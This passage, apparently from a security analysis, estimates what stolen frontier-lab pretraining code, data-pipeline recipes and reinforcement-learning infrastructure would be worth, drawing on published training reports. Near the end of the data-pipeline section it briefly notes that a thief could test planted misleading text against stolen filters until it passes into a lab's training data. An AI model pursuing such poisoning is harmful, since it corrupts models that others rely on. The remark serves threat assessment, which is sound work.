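The developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, had more trouble. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) summarises their account. Throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when they went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to retune the parallelism to recover it. Loading the data took more than eight hours at one point because processes were blocking each other's access to files. The team also made training faster by debugging. Fixing a mismatch between two number formats gave a 13.7% gain, and removing unnecessary padding gave another 14.5%. If those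 two gains multiply, they come to 30%, more than the 25% gain from raising MFU from 40% to 50%.

*K2-Horizon* provides the fullest public record. The release includes 17 code repositories, 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs. The team borrowed freely from published work, taking the depth and width of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and first aiming for about the same batch size as DeepSeek-V3, 67 million tokens. In small tests, halving the batch reduced the training loss (the model's prediction error) by 3% to 5%, but the gain on text held back for testing was about 1% at most, and one model did slightly worse. The team halved the batch despite this mixed evidence. The largest run still had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the error), and the team had to roll it back to earlier checkpoints.

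The resulting models are competitive with other open models of their size. The largest ranks first or second on most programming and agent tests against four open-weight models released around the same time, but it is weaker on expert-level science. A thief could therefore download a complete, working codebase and training recipe for a model in that class.

### Reliability at the largest scale

Few organisations have clusters of 100,000 chips, and little has been published about training on them. The best public source is Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) predicts a failure every 18 minutes at that size. Restarting all the chips takes about 10 minutes, leaving about eight minutes of training out of every 18, or about 44%.

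Their solution treats each copy of the model as a separate unit, so when a chip fails, only its copy goes offline and the others keep running. The repaired copy fetches the current weights directly from healthy chips. It contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, and the next gradient exchange synchronizes it with the other copies. This reduced each stall to about three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

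By that measure, the same amount of training would take 45% less time. If a run on the old system cost $500 million, the new one would save about $225 million, more than twice the saving from raising MFU from 40% to 50%. But only someone with an enormous cluster could use it. Meta's ordinary recovery method already kept a job on 32,000 chips training 95% to 97% of the time.

Some of the knowledge needed at this scale is hard to copy. Numerical faults interrupted the 32,000-chip job 37 times, including wrong results that chips produced without reporting an error. The engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly became huge. Meta's paper describes the company's diagnostic tools, but a thief would still need people who could use them.

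Academic work offers less help here. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recovery scheme for clusters of up to 600,000 chips, but tests it only in simulation. *FailBench* (2026) reports that nobody had published a direct comparison of the main recovery methods on the same cluster. A lab that regularly trains on 100,000 chips will have learned from its own failures which methods work, and its code would contain at least some of that knowledge.

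### Number formats and optimisers

Using fewer bits for each number speeds up arithmetic and saves memory, but rounding errors can ruin a training run. Public frameworks already handle 8-bit training well. On NVIDIA's GB200, DeepSeek-V3 trained 22% faster with an 8-bit format than with a 16-bit one. Megatron Core also supports 4-bit training. A lab that had made 4-bit arithmetic reliable throughout a frontier run would have a secret worth stealing, but its lead might not last long, because NVIDIA sells the chips that do this arithmetic and has a strong incentive to publish methods that show how fast they can run.

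The optimiser, which updates the weights, is another likely place for secrets. Most models in recent years have used AdamW, which adjusts every weight separately. Muon, a newer public method, treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the size of the update in different directions. NVIDIA says Muon needs significantly fewer training steps than AdamW.

Muon was awkward to use on large clusters because it needs the whole gradient matrix, and frameworks usually split matrices between chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a solution that assigns whole matrices to chips and balances the load with a packing algorithm. Some values in the attention mechanism can also grow without limit in very large models, and Megatron Core now includes a published fix, MuonClip. Public work on Muon continues. For example, *EnergyCal* (2026) tests a way to reduce loss spikes in mixture-of-experts models.

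An optimiser can thus go from a published idea to a standard option in free software, with its main problems solved publicly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include optimisers, number formats and scaling laws among their examples of algorithmic insights, but all the specific ones they cite are published. A lab may have a better optimiser than Muon, and outsiders would probably not notice.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

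Trying several settings at full size costs too much for any lab, so labs train small models, find the best settings for them and work out how those settings should change with scale. A rule that gives the right full-size settings the first time can save the cost of an entire failed run.

*K2-Horizon* contains such a rule for the learning rate, η. In small experiments, the best value fell with the square root of N, the number of weights each token uses:

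η ∝ 1/√N.

The smallest model has 0.88 billion weights and trained at a peak learning rate of 0.0008. The largest uses 23.6 billion weights per token, about 27 times as many. The rule divides the learning rate by √27, or 5.2, which gives 0.00015. The team used 0.00014.

A loss curve records how a model's error falls during training. When the team scaled the settings together, four models of very different sizes produced nearly the same curve after adjustment for size. A lab could therefore use a small model's curve to detect early that a large run is going wrong.

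The tests for mixture-of-experts models were noisy, and the team used them only to support keeping the same starting learning rate. The largest K2-Horizon pretraining run was also well below the frontier. It took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operation rule, roughly a fifteenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Small-run results often fail at scale, so these rules would be worth more to a thief if a lab had checked them at fifteen times the computation. Labs do not publish those checks.

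### How much is left to steal

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence that private methods matter little at the frontier. The paper examines how training computation, release period and developer explain the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computation accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. Private methods mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others for the same result.

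The study measures the value of a pretraining codebase only indirectly. It counts computation in operations, not dollars, so if a faster framework gives a lab more operations for its money, the resulting improvement counts as an effect of computation. The 80% to 90% figure therefore doesn't measure the value of framework code. The study is better evidence about recipes, but a company's advantage also reflects good data, fine-tuning and the use of stronger models as teachers. DeepSeek, whose training software NVIDIA has adopted, came out only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft came out about 60 times as efficient. That difference is hard to explain if the measure mainly reflects pretraining engineering.

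The study also found large differences within companies. After adjusting for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their computation as those at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects specialisation and errors in the data. Still, with this much variation, a thief who takes a company's codebase can't count on matching its best results. The configuration and logs of one very good run might be worth more than the rest of the repository.

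Public work has closed most of the gap with labs' private framework code for anyone with up to about 30,000 chips. Free software trains models with more than a trillion weights, and open teams have found and fixed many of the ordinary faults. On larger clusters the gap is probably still wide, though Meta has published one important part of the solution.

The recipe's value is harder to judge. K2-Horizon, DeepSeek and others have published enough to train a strong model. Open models lag closed ones by only a short time, which suggests that closed labs have no huge secret advantage in pretraining, unless distillation hides it. The remaining secrets are mostly evidence from very large runs. That evidence could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a rival about to start such a run, but very little to a team that can only afford a run of the size K2-Horizon has already documented.

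### Verdict on the five tests

Framework code scores worst on portability. Meta, for example, designed its recovery system around its own network, where messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. A thief with a different network would have to rewrite much of the system. Learning-rate rules and training schedules need far less adaptation.

The framework is the more useful of the two to an intruder who wants the weights, because it must specify where the checkpoints are stored. K2-Horizon's checkpoints are copied to Amazon's cloud storage by a scheduled job. The equivalent code at a closed lab would show an intruder where to look and might contain the access keys. Cluster-management software, which a former Google employee stole, could help in the same way.

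| Test | Framework code | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the public equivalent | Small up to about 30,000 chips, probably large above that | Moderate, and largest for runs bigger than any with a public record |
| Share of the value in the code | Medium: the largest clusters also need experienced staff | High, if the files include logs of large runs |
| Portability | Low to medium | High, except for settings tied to particular chips |
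| Shelf life | About a year, less if the thief changes chips or model design | Perhaps a year for settings, longer for records of failed large runs |
| Use as a step to further theft | High | Low |

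## Data pipelines

Most of the software in a data pipeline is conventional, and good free versions exist. A thief would be more interested in the lab's decisions about which text to keep, how much of each kind to use and when to use it during training. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often treat these decisions as "closely guarded trade secrets", even when they publish a model's weights.

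### From web crawl to clean text

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from its pre-2023 snapshots. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Fetching pages and following links takes only ordinary code, but someone has to choose where the crawler starts. *Olmo 3* describes a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs. Text extraction, deduplication and several filters reduced these to about 108 million documents.

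Common Crawl supplies text already extracted from web pages, but the extraction is not very good. Li and colleagues trained identical models on three versions of the same pages and scored them on 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 100. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two free extractors, resiliparse and trafilatura, scored 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose resiliparse because it was eight times as fast as trafilatura. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) later reported that a third free extractor, jusText, produced 28.6% more high-quality text than trafilatura. In each case the comparison was the expensive part, and its result is a single line of code.

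A standard deduplication method, MinHash, gives each document a set of short numerical fingerprints. The chance that a given fingerprint matches between two documents equals their similarity, s, which is the share of all their word sequences that appear in both. Penedo and colleagues used 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight matched in any group. The probability of that is

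1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

These settings catch about 77% of pairs that are 75% similar, but only 5% of pairs that are half alike.

The deduplication algorithm is public, but the team had to find out by experiment how widely to apply it. They first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. Models trained on the remaining four trillion tokens were barely better than models trained without deduplication. The team then tested one 2013 snapshot and found that a model trained on text the process had deleted did better than one trained on the text it had kept. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced much better models.

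In code, the difference between removing duplicates across a whole dataset and removing them within each part is little more than where a loop begins. The Nemotron-CC and Olmo 3 pipelines both remove duplicates globally, which may work because they also sort the remaining text by quality. A thief who copied one setting without the steps around it could make the data worse.

### Choosing which pages to keep

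The simplest filters are rules about a page's appearance. Penedo and colleagues compared a good dataset with a bad one on more than 50 statistics, picked 16 promising thresholds and tested each in a small training run. The three rules they kept remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. A programmer who knew the thresholds could write the filter in a few minutes.

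Classifiers made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues trained a simple one on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The result depended heavily on the good examples. The language model scored 41.0 on the 22 tasks when they came from a set of instructions and answers and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", but only 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. The team kept only the top 10% of pages, and keeping 20% cut the score to 38.7. Human judgements of quality also proved of limited use in choosing training text, so a thief could not easily reproduce the filter by common sense.

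To make FineWeb-Edu, a more selective version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small model to imitate the ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3.

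Su and colleagues at NVIDIA found that the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers agreed on only about 10% of the documents that either rated highly. They therefore combined three classifiers and took each page's highest score. This classed 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the individual classifiers, without lowering the trained model's average score.

### Mixing, rewriting and ordering

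The next step is to set the proportions of different kinds of text. The Olmo 3 team sorted web pages into 24 topics, each with 20 quality levels. To choose the topic proportions, they trained many models with 30 million weights on different mixtures. For each test task, they fitted an equation that predicted performance from the proportions, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does. They also repeated the best pages. In one example, the pipeline discards the bottom 40% of a topic and uses the top 5% seven times.

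A lab can also have a model rewrite its text. NVIDIA used one with 12 billion weights to turn poor pages into Wikipedia-style prose, and good pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. This produced more than 1.8 trillion tokens. In a controlled test, rewriting the poor pages raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0, although the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate. The code only sends pages to a model and saves the replies, so most of the recipe is in the prompts and the choice of pages.

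Finally, the order of the training data matters. The Olmo 3 team trained its larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of the broad mixture, then on 100 billion tokens from 24 sources, and then on long documents. In the middle stage, web pages supplied only 27% of the text, and most of the rest was mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning. To test a candidate source for that stage, the team trained a model on five billion tokens of it and five billion of web text, then compared it with a model trained on ten billion tokens of web text alone.

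### What better data is worth

The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the same model and number of training tokens and change only the data. Two recent experiments use DCLM, the DataComp-LM dataset, as their baseline. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) tests Darwin-CC, a dataset cleaned using a strategy designed by an AI system. *CuraWeb* (2026) tests a method that balances quality, repetition and variety.

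| Experiment | Training | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.7 billion weights, 350 billion tokens | FineWeb: 33% on MMLU | FineWeb-Edu: 37% |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion weights, 280 billion tokens | FineWeb-Edu: 37.3% on MMLU | DCLM: 50.8% |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | DCLM: 53.4% on MMLU | Best part of Nemotron-CC: 59.0% |
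| *Data Darwinism Part II* | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | DCLM: average of 42.4 | Darwin-CC: 44.1 |
| *CuraWeb* | 200 billion tokens | DCLM: average of 46.3 | CuraWeb: 48.1 |

Scores from different rows aren't comparable. Penedo and colleagues' small model scored 33.6% on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while Li and colleagues' much larger model scored 26.3%, barely better than guessing, after training on 140 billion tokens of the same dataset. The two teams probably marked the answers differently.

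In Li and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM scored 38.3% on MMLU, while one of the same size trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The DCLM model also did better on both of the paper's broader averages. It used half the tokens and therefore half the computation, so DCLM's compute multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is at least 2. That would halve the cost of a frontier run if it held at that scale.

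Data mixtures can have an even larger measured effect. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained models with a billion weights on text from 64 sources and topics. A model trained on their best mixture needed 3.05 times fewer steps to match one that used each source in proportion to its size. This multiplier would save $336 million on a $500 million run, and it would give a lead of about a year if public methods improve threefold annually.

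Few serious developers would use the sources in their natural proportions, though, so a thief would gain much less than that. A thief who already had the data could also find a reasonable mixture with fairly little computation. Chen and colleagues' rule of about three small models per source implies 195 models for 64 sources. If each has 30 million weights and trains on three billion tokens, the whole search takes about 10²⁰ operations, less than a fifth of the computation for one of their billion-weight models.

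### Why a page of settings can be so valuable

Individual experiments on data are also cheap by a lab's standards. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes training a billion-weight model on 45 billion tokens in about 48 hours on eight H100 chips, which cost about $770 at the $2 per chip-hour used in *Olmo 3*. Penedo and colleagues estimate that their 70 or more models took 80,000 chip-hours, or $160,000 at that price. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments, and each run at the largest of their standard scales took about 7,300 chip-hours.

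A recipe can be worth far more than it cost to find, because a lab can apply the same filter to a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a filter with a multiplier of 1.1 over the best public one could save tens of millions of dollars, and it might be only one prompt and one threshold. A thief with different chips could also use the filter, because the pipeline's output is text.

Other developers already reuse published recipes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese project rebuilt the FineWeb-Edu filter with the original prompt and procedure, changing only the model that rated the pages. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes Hebrew models whose developers took the proportions for some of their English text from the third training stage of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano V2. A thief with a private recipe could likewise start from settings that someone else had tested.

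### What the thief would still lack

The code does not include the data. Anyone can download old Common Crawl snapshots, but a lab's private crawl may contain pages that have since changed or disappeared. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) used a public list of 12.8 million images and captions, but only 8.77 million were still recoverable because many links had died. Licensed archives require a contract, and a company's conversations with its users are not on the web. The thief could try to steal the cleaned text too, but a full training set can take up many terabytes.

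A stolen classifier might solve part of this problem. If the lab had trained it on private conversations as examples of good text, the thief could use it to find similar text on the public web. But if the lab's training mixture draws 10% of its tokens from a licensed archive, the thief would still need a substitute for that archive.

When one source in a data mixture is replaced, the relative proportions of the others can still be useful. Chen and colleagues changed their set of sources five times, kept the relative proportions of the unaffected ones and recalculated the rest. This preserved 95% of the gain from a full recalculation and needed 74% fewer small training runs. This method works less well when the old and new sources affect performance on the same tasks.

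The length of the thief's run matters as well. Suppose a source has N tokens, the run uses R tokens in total, and the developer is willing to repeat any source up to k times. The source's share of the mixture, p, cannot then exceed

p ≤ kN/R.

A 50-billion-token dataset used four times could supply 3.3% of a six-trillion-token training run, but only 1.3% of a fifteen-trillion-token run. A thief who trained on more tokens than the victim would therefore have to change the data mixture.

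Strict filters run into the same limit. DCLM has 3.8 trillion tokens, but Su and colleagues estimate that only about a trillion remain after removing near-duplicates. Over a trillion training tokens, their full Nemotron-CC dataset performed about as well as DCLM, and it contains roughly four times as much distinct text. They then trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. If they had tuned their recipe for short runs, they could have chosen the wrong dataset for this longer one.

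In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering is necessary at all. They trained models for many passes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, however long they trained. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually had a lower prediction error with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version.

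Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens without filtering could beat using one standard set of filters once a training run reaches about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 15,000 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5, so filtering in general is unlikely to become obsolete soon. Particular filter thresholds could become outdated much sooner, since a lab with more computation may need to loosen them.

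### Whether small experiments predict large runs

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains that most methods for choosing a training data mixture compare candidates on small models and rely on the ranking being the same for large ones. If the ranking changes, a thief could copy a carefully tested mixture and get nothing from it.

The assumption that small models predict which data will work best for larger ones holds up fairly well at the sizes public researchers can afford. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several scales. Scores from models with about 400 million weights correlated at 0.84 with scores from models with 7 billion, and scores from models with about 3 billion weights correlated at 0.98. Chen and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.89 or higher between billion-weight models and models with at least 15 million weights, but only 0.73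 for models with a million weights. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a data mixture for the middle stage of training, chosen on a model with 8 billion weights, also beat manual tuning on one with 16 billion.

According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small models become unreliable when the aim is to improve mathematics and programming as well as general ability, because they haven't been trained enough to do those tasks. Teams with plenty of computation use mid-sized models instead, but many research institutes can't afford to. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the ranking reversed as computation increased.

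The largest models in Li and colleagues' scale comparison took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly 1/12,000 of the estimate for GPT-5. Nothing public shows how well data mixtures transfer across such a large difference in training compute, so here too a lab's records of its large runs could be worth more than the settings.

### The free tools

Penedo and colleagues released datatrove, the library they used to build FineWeb, with code to reproduce their results. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator includes deduplication tools and a version of the Nemotron-CC pipeline, and NVIDIA also released its quality classifiers. Ai2 published its deduplication software, its data recipes, nine trillion tokens of cleaned source text and the exact mixture it used for Olmo 3. A thief can therefore download both the software for each step and a tested set of choices for using it.

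Less has been published about data other than English web text. Su and colleagues tested their methods only on English, and Penedo and colleagues used no books or speech transcripts. A frontier lab's code for those sources could be well ahead of public methods. Its crawler could be too, because running one at scale takes considerable expertise. For ordinary web text, a stolen pipeline would probably save a competent team a few months at most, some of which they would spend connecting it to their own storage.

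Recipes seem to keep their value surprisingly long for such a busy field. DCLM, released in June 2024, was still the strongest general-purpose baseline in *CuraWeb* in July 2026, and the new method beat it by less than two points. However, the developers of LLM-jp-4 switched to an updated corpus partway through training because data and methods had improved since they started. AI systems may also make private recipes lose value sooner by rediscovering them, and the Darwin-CC result suggests that they can already design competitive ones.

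### Pipeline code and recipe on the five tests

| Test | Pipeline code | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the public equivalent | Small for English web text, probably larger for crawlers and other sources | Probably moderate, and largest where a lab has checked its choices in big runs |
| Share of the value in the code | Low to medium, because the data is elsewhere | High for prompts and thresholds, medium for mixtures that use private sources |
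| Portability | Medium, because of links to internal storage | High across chips, lower across datasets and run lengths |
| Shelf life | Short, since free tools already do most of the work | Perhaps one to two years |
| Use as a step to further theft | High if it reveals where user data is stored or contains access keys | Low |

The recipe scores low on the last test, with one exception. Someone who wanted to plant misleading text in a lab's future training data could test the text against the stolen filters and rewrite it until it passed.

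## Reinforcement-learning infrastructure

A lab's reinforcement-learning code has three parts: an engine that runs the cycle of attempts, scores and weight updates; the settings of the algorithm that updates the weights; and the tasks with their graders. Good engines are available for free, and open teams have worked out many of the settings. Private tasks and graders are probably harder to replace.

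### How the loop runs

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 106 billion weights from the company Prime Intellect. In each step of its reinforcement learning, the model attempted 256 tasks 16 times each, for a total of 4,096 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each. A grader scored every attempt, and the algorithm compared the 16 attempts at each task with one another.

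A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does this by giving each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

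Generating the attempts takes most of the computation. Prime Intellect used 44 eight-chip servers for generation and 16 for training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generation also took most of the time and energy in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. A small program called the orchestrator passes finished attempts to the training chips and sends the updated weights back to the generating chips.

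If the two groups of chips took turns, each would spend much of its time waiting for the other, and the short attempts in a batch would wait for the longest. Prime Intellect's engine instead keeps generating with slightly old weights and swaps in the new ones partway through an attempt. A step took about 1,500 seconds with this method and more than twice as long without it. The drawback is that a single attempt may come from several versions of the model, so the engine throws away attempts that span too many.

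The two groups also run different software, which can give the same token different probabilities even when the weights are identical. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this mismatch can crash a run several days in. Their fix is to ignore any token whose probability in the training software is less than half or more than five times its probability in the generating software. A thief would need only those two numbers and a line of code to copy this fix.

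### The free engines

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) identifies eleven public engines that run their own training loop, offer several algorithms and have at least 2,000 stars on GitHub. They include ByteDance's verl, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, Prime Intellect's prime-rl, SkyRL, and OpenRLHF, which has no company behind it. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends OpenRLHF to people who don't want to build the infrastructure themselves, and describes another engine, slime, as better suited to large runs that need training and generation closely integrated.

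These public engines contain many of the ideas that make the loop fast. Prime Intellect took its method of updating weights mid-attempt from two earlier public projects and used free software, vLLM, for generation. *Olmo 3* reports a fourfold speedup in reinforcement learning from Ai2's own improvements, and Ai2 released that code too. A private engine could still be faster, but its value to a thief would depend on how much faster it is than a public engine with these improvements.

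Software for running the model's code is harder to get for free. When a model attempts a programming task, the engine has to execute the model's code in a sealed container, or sandbox. Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. With Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, each command took up to 2.5 seconds, although the code should have run in milliseconds. The company built a faster way to run commands and aimed to fit 256 sandboxes on each server. It describes the design in detail but runs the system as its own cloud service.

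A frontier lab's reinforcement-learning software probably handles long tasks and large clusters better than open software does. INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning used 480 chips, and much larger runs have little public documentation. Senghaas and colleagues say open infrastructure still has "notable shortcomings" compared with the labs' private systems, though they presumably judged those systems from outside.

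### Matching DeepSeek's result

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with a paper about how it worked. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied its method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a set of American competition mathematics problems. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to match that score in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They started with plain GRPO, reached only 30%, and suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details.

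Five changes closed the gap. The scores are averages over 32 repetitions of the test.

| Change | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong filtering | Ignores attempts cut off by the length limit instead of marking them wrong | 30% | 36% |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 36% | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Gradually lowers the score as an attempt approaches the limit | 38% | 41% |
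| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, so longer attempts count for more | 41% | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Drops tasks the model always or never solves, and draws more until the batch is full | 42% | 50% |

Clip-higher changes one number in GRPO, the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability. The limit is usually a factor of 1.2, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. The model therefore keeps repeating what it already does and stops trying alternatives. To counter this, Yu and colleagues raised the factor to 1.28.

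The team added the changes one after another, so the table doesn't show what each would do alone. Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, but it might have given less if it had come first. The final model passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but it saved less than half the computation because dynamic sampling generates many attempts and then discards them.

All five changes would fit on a page. The team also needed suitable tasks, so they assembled 17,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple rule could check. When an answer was awkward to check, they had a model rewrite the question. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 became one whose answer was the sum of 11, 2 and 6, so the grader only had to check for 19.

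This reproduced a side experiment, in mathematics only, and didn't match R1 itself. ByteDance is also a large AI developer with its own engine, so a smaller team might have needed longer. But about two months after R1's release, ByteDance had found a set of changes that worked at least as well as whatever DeepSeek had left out, and the code is now public.

### Comparing recipes by compute

A training recipe that outperforms others in a short run can fall behind them in a longer one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out which choices still help as computation increases. At $2 per chip-hour, a price for H100s, that is $800,000. The actual cost was probably higher because they used newer chips.

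They measured the share of attempts that solved held-out mathematics problems, and fitted this curve to each run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R is the success rate after C chip-hours, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. M is the number of chip-hours needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The team compared their own recipe, ScaleRL, with those from DeepSeek, DAPO, Mistral and the Chinese company MiniMax on a model with 8 billion weights. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 0.61. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours. The comparison may favour ScaleRL, since its designers also set up the other recipes. They had to alter DAPO's sampling to suit their code, though they gave it a larger batch to compensate.

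ScaleRL combines only published methods, and the team tested each by removing it and training again for 16,000 chip-hours. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000. A developer can therefore judge a recipe without completing the full run, though the fitted values show that the test must still be fairly long.

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Chip-hours to half the gain |
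|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

After 2,542 chip-hours, the standard version has made half its eventual gain. On the fitted curve, the version with longer attempts has made only about 6% of its eventual gain by then. A team that stopped the test there would choose the standard version, although longer attempts produce a better model in the end. The ceilings are 0.610 for the standard version and 0.645 for longer attempts, with a margin of error of about 0.02, so the difference is probably real.

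A compute multiplier can't fully describe choices that change the ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. With the rest of that recipe unchanged, a rival without the fix could not reach 0.55 with any amount of computation. However, the fix made little difference to the same model once the other parts of ScaleRL were in place. MiniMax had published this fix, so nobody needed to steal it, but a similar secret setting might be decisive for one thief and useless to another who had already solved the problem some other way.

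### Too many published methods

Researchers publish methods faster than anyone can test them at scale. Pan counted 1,598 papers published between January 2025 and June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement-learning method for language models. By October 2026, only 37 of those methods had been added to any of the seven engines he tracked. The engines' developers rarely rejected the others publicly, and about 95% never came up in the engines' public discussions.

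Successful methods spread quickly. GSPO, a method from July 2025 that evaluates whole attempts instead of single tokens, was in a public engine within three days and is now in all seven. Methods that reached an engine took a median of about 30 days. Most of the popular methods appear in the engines as just one or two settings.

A popular method such as GSPO may not work as published. Khatri and colleagues had to raise one of its limits from the published 0.0001 to about 0.004 before it performed nearly as well as the best alternative. Senghaas and colleagues saw their scores collapse with GSPO in a test that used attempts from much older versions of the model. Both teams ended up using a different approach.

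A thief could learn from a lab's settings file which few of these 1,598 methods the lab had chosen, and with what values. The lab's logs would be even more useful, because public records of failure are scarce. Pan found that only 48 of the 7,075 discussion threads opened on the seven engines' sites since January 2025 reported a training failure. Labs keep some of this secret, and xAI has made claims about stolen post-training secrets. Still, the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models mention eight of the 13 most widely adopted public methods, which suggests that developers of strong models use many of the same techniques as everyone else.

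### What open runs have matched

INTELLECT-3 allows a fairly direct comparison between an open recipe and a company's private one. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already developed into its own finished version. Prime Intellect's work took two months on 512 chips, including experiments. Prime Intellect ran all the tests in the table itself.

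| Test | INTELLECT-3 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 90.3 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

The open recipe beat Z.ai's on all four tests, which is good evidence that stealing Z.ai's settings from that time would not have helped much on tasks like these. INTELLECT-3 scored below the larger GLM-4.6 on every test, and below DeepSeek-V3.2 on all but mathematics. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when the run ended.

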